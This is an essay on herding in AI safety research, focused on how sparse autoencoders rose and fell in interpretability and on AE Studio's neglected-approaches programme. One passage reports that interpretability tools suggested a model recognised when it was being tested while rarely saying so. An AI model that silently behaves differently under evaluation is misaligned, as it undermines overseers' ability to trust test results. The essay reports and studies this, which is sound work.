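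Work on easy problems can also lead to progress on hard ones. A commenter compared Wentworth to the language researchers who insisted that neural networks were learning only surface patterns and making no progress on real understanding, a view that became harder to defend as the networks improved. Wentworth replied that alignment work should be general enough to stay useful once researchers have solved the rest of the problem. The test is sensible, but applying it requires guessing what the full solution will look like.

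AI safety does seem to have crowded onto easy problems, as predicted, at least if "hard" means work aimed directly at superintelligence. The post *PSA* claims that almost nobody in AI safety works directly on aligning superintelligent systems, although much of the field hopes to help indirectly. The post, whose authors work in AI safety but not on alignment, takes no position on whether the shortage is bad and concedes that what counts as direct work is debatable.

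Much of the dispute is about how much time the field has. One of the harsher critics of mainstream AI safety thinks the field would eventually solve the real problems by working outwards from easy ones, but far too slowly. Wentworth thinks interpretability would plausibly be on track if the field had about ten times as long as it seems to have. Two people could therefore agree about everything else in the post but disagree about whether the field should change course, because one expects superintelligence within a few years and the other expects it in fifty.

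### Whether researchers' efforts add up

Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that more people would help much even if they took on the hard problems, because each alignment researcher with a promising vision tends to pursue it alone instead of combining efforts with others. In a deliberately crude version of the argument, every vision would succeed after 30 years of study, so adding more visionaries would not make the first success come any sooner.

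Adding researchers helps if most research visions lead nowhere and nobody knows which ones. If ten researchers pursue separate ideas, each with a 5 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 40 per cent. The tenth researcher makes it more likely that somebody has an idea that works, even though they don't speed up the other nine.

Another reply was that researchers already combine their efforts in interpretability and scalable oversight, where several groups work on related questions. They do, but this also helps explain the crowding. People can build on one another's results when those are easy to check, so the easier problems attract people who want colleagues as well as those who want quick publications.

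The same critic suggested that a direction may not be very productive if someone has spent many years on it and nobody has joined. But the absence of collaborators is weak evidence against a direction if nobody would have paid them to work on it. Another commenter reported that most people they talk to believe they must fit someone else's idea of AI safety research to get paid, and thought these people were mostly right.

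Convergence can also be evidence that a problem matters. In a podcast interview, Wentworth said that he, Scott Garrabrant and Paul Christiano had come from very different starting points to basically the same problem of what abstraction is and where human concepts come from. Three people reaching the same question separately would each add some evidence that it matters, but these three had been reading and discussing related work for years. Wentworth also said that people tend to converge the longer they stay in the field. This is a weak sign because, as in the story of Alice and Bob, people who don't converge may leave. Unless the theorists really were more independent, it would be inconsistent to attribute agreement among a few of them to insight and agreement among hundreds of experimenters to selection.

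### AE Studio's neglected approaches

AE Studio, a software consultancy that also does alignment research, argues that people and money in the field are concentrated on too few agendas. It says that most possible approaches are unexplored and that nobody knows which ideas will solve alignment, so it backs many long shots, hoping that at least one works.

This is sound if the long shots are good enough. If 20 independent approaches each have a 2 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 33 per cent. If each has only a 0.1 per cent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 2 per cent, and the money might do more good in a crowded direction.

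Part of the case comes from a spring 2024 survey of about 125 alignment researchers, reported in AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*. AE Studio recruited nearly all of them through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and gave $40 to charity for each eligible response. About 80 per cent had funding for their work, about 75 per cent had done it for more than a year, and 18 per cent were leading or helping to lead an alignment organisation. One person who abandoned the questionnaire suspected that it mostly reached junior people with time to spare. The figures on funding and experience are some evidence against this, but they can't show that the sample was representative.

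Respondents generally thought that current research was not on track to solve alignment before human-level AI arrived, and that existing agendas did not cover the plausible approaches well. They were most excited about evaluations and interpretability, and least excited about theory. AE Studio now claims on its website that fewer than one in ten alignment researchers expect today's methods to solve the problem in time. The claim is undated, but if the figure comes from the 2024 survey, it is well over two years old.

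AE Studio suspects that researchers like evaluations and interpretability because progress there is quick, measurable and prestigious. But the respondents may have thought these directions were best, and the field could be off track because it has too few people, not because its directions are wrong. The respondents' doubts about coverage support the programme better. However, AE Studio expects its own approaches to fall mostly under theory, which the same respondents rated lowest, so although they wanted wider coverage, they apparently didn't want much more of the kind of work AE Studio had in mind.

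The survey also provides evidence against one form of herding. Respondents accurately predicted how their colleagues would rank research directions, whereas the language researchers in the 2022 survey described earlier badly misjudged what their field believed. A mistaken belief that everyone else liked interpretability therefore does not explain its popularity. Respondents could still have been in a cascade, because people in a cascade sincerely hold the opinions they have copied.

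The programme's results are hard to judge. Shallow Review's *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach* estimates that it has the equivalent of 15 full-time staff and lists three papers, on making models more honest by making their internal representations of themselves and others more alike, on the dynamics inside language models, and on models' reports of subjective experience. AE Studio has also developed GRAM, which is meant to confine dangerous knowledge to modules that people can switch off. A US Defense Department marketplace has classed GRAM as "awardable", which only means that officials may buy it. We would also need to know how many neglected ideas AE Studio has tried and dropped to tell whether such ideas do better than popular ones.

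AE Studio's programme may have its own bias towards easy problems. It gives researchers engineers and computing power so that they can quickly find out which ideas work, and it prefers methods that make models more capable as well as safer. An idea that needs ten years of theory would probably fail such a test. AI companies also have a commercial reason to develop methods that make models more capable, so those methods may not stay neglected for long.

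### How sparse autoencoders became popular

Interpretability is a useful case because it is crowded, yet even Wentworth thinks it might reach the core of the problem. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay written before the boom, already called reverse-engineering neural networks probably the most broadly respected direction in the field.

Researchers had hoped to find neurons that each stood for one concept, but many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated ones. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons, or direction. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions. It learns a long list of them and rewrites the network's internal state **x** as a sum of a few:

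$$\mathbf{x}\approx\sum_j z_j\mathbf{d}_j$$

Here each $\mathbf{d}_j$ is a direction and $z_j$ is how active it is, and nearly all the $z_j$ are zero. Training rewards the autoencoder for reconstructing $\mathbf{x}$ accurately with few active directions. It doesn't directly reward finding the concepts the network uses, so researchers have to check for that separately.

Teams at Anthropic and the start-up Conjecture introduced sparse autoencoders for language models in 2023. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes the excitement that followed and the tens of millions of dollars that went into the field. In an April 2024 update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were to scale up sparse autoencoders and study them further. The essay *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still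 promising* attributes much of the method's popularity to the charisma of Neel Nanda, who leads that team, and to the many young researchers he was mentoring.

In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) recalls trying to improve the autoencoders' mediocre scores for reconstructing a model's activity in readable form, without knowing whether this helped with anything. Nanda doesn't think the team learned much in the first half of 2024. This fits Wentworth's account well, because the scores gave skilled people a steady sense of progress.

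### The test at Google DeepMind

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues then tried the method on a practical task, detecting harmful user requests to a chatbot, and reported the results in March 2025. They trained detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 others from different sources, some disguised with unfamiliar jailbreaks. They hoped that a detector built from a few readable concepts would work better on unfamiliar examples than a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activity.

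The linear probes were nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar examples. A detector that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit even the training examples. One that used about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the probes on unfamiliar examples. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Probes also did worse when they were given only the autoencoder's reconstruction, which suggests that the autoencoder loses relevant information.

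The comparison slightly understated how useful the autoencoders were, because the team had used them to find quirks in the data, such as differences in formatting, and removed those quirks before training the probes. Otherwise, the probes might have learned the quirks instead of harmful intent.

Smith and colleagues gave basic research on sparse autoencoders lower priority after this result and other studies, which had found that the method did poorly at detecting concepts, removing knowledge from a model and steering its behaviour. This result alone would not have changed their direction. They speculated that the field had somewhat over-invested in sparse autoencoders, but they did not say that everyone should stop working on them, and still valued them for investigating mysterious failures.

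Other leaders drew different conclusions about interpretability as a whole. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) notes that a month later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, called for more interpretability research and predicted something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years. But according to the podcaster Robert Wiblin, Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field, which would deeply and reliably reveal what an AI is thinking, is probably dead.

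### Where the method stands in 2026

Later work has mostly supported the doubts. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial data from known features and checked how many of those features the autoencoders could find. In the more realistic of two versions, three of the four leading designs found only 7 to 9 per cent and the best found 43 per cent, although all four had good reconstruction scores.

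Korznikov and colleagues also compared normal autoencoders for real language models with versions in which they fixed key parts at random values or let those parts move only a limited distance from those values. The best possible score on each test is 1.

| Test | Normal training | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How interpretable the features seem | 0.90 | 0.87 |
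| Detecting concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing the model's behaviour | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The standard scores barely distinguished good sparse autoencoders from partly random ones, and researchers had spent years trying to raise scores of this kind. This doesn't show that sparse autoencoders find nothing real, because the partly random versions still learned something.

Sparse autoencoders still have some uses. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies and recommends starting with a simple probe when researchers already know which concept they want to detect. Sparse autoencoders are more attractive for discovering concepts nobody thought to look for. Nanda had reached much the same conclusion earlier.

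Even the original reason for using them is now in dispute. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability start-up Goodfire, argued that much of the field, Cammarata included, had misread the classic evidence for superposition. In early checks of one large language model, about 90 per cent of the neuron responses that Cammarata examined had one main function. *I Can See Everything* (2026) reports that people at OpenAI who don't work on interpretability hailed a historic breakthrough, while interpretability researchers called the work fine. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* cautions that Cammarata may be wrong about the finding or about what it means. If Cammarata is right, hundreds of researchers relied on the same misreading, so their agreement was little more evidence than one person's opinion.

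Meanwhile, other interpretability tools have become useful. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes how Anthropic translated the internal activity of its model Claude Opus 4.6 into plain English before releasing it. In 10 of 16 evaluations, the translations suggested that the model recognised that it was being tested more than 5 per cent of the time, although it rarely said so. So the failure of one popular method is weak evidence against interpretability research as a whole.

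### Herding or healthy correction

Sparse autoencoders may have been a reasonable gamble in 2023. Smith and colleagues think the large investment made most sense when it seemed possible that the method would transform the rest of interpretability. A small chance of an enormous benefit can justify many people's time, even though most such gambles fail. The delay in comparing the method with linear probes is harder to defend. Probes were already familiar and needed little compute, so researchers could have run the comparison much earlier.

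| What to look at | If people copied one another | If people weighed the evidence | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| How people came to join | Through the same mentors and papers | From different starting points | Two teams introduced the method, but many others followed the same mentor and shared a belief in superposition |
| Comparison with simpler methods | Late | Early | More than a year after the method took off |
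| Response to bad results | Everyone leaves, or nobody does | People leave the uses where the method lost | DeepMind cut back but kept it for exploration, and others went on publishing |

The growth of the crowd looks at least partly like herding. DeepMind's change of direction looks much more like a correction, because the team published its methods, results and reasons, so others could judge the argument instead of just copying the decision. The bad results were not fully independent, though, since at least one researcher, Arthur Conmy, worked on both the DeepMind study and the earlier one on removing knowledge.

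Some of the people who left later may have been copying others too. The essay on the popped bubble calls the backlash an overcorrection and mentions people who say flatly that sparse autoencoders don't work, which DeepMind's team had not said. People who repeat a conclusion without its qualifications are probably following a reputation more than the evidence.

DeepMind's decision is also a partial counterexample to Wentworth, because the team stopped even though it had plenty of visible results. But its members had secure jobs at a large company. A junior researcher whose next grant depended on papers about sparse autoencoders would have found it much harder to stop.

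The Google DeepMind interpretability team's new approach may reduce the streetlight effect or make it worse. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends choosing a goal that matters for safety, finding a task that can measure progress towards it today, and trying the simplest methods first. Nanda aims to check exploratory work after about two weeks. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that this will select for work that does well on the measure rather than work that produces understanding. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision* adds that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their discoveries would be useful.

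These are good reasons to let some people work without such tests, but the team had already been trying to improve a number, the reconstruction score. A better score was useful only if it tracked something else, whereas beating a linear probe at spotting harmful requests would have been useful in itself.

DeepMind also called on other researchers to join its new approach. If many do, newcomers will again struggle to tell whether those researchers were persuaded or just followed a respected team. Researchers in any popular agenda, including AI control, could make this easier to tell by writing down now which results would persuade them to leave.
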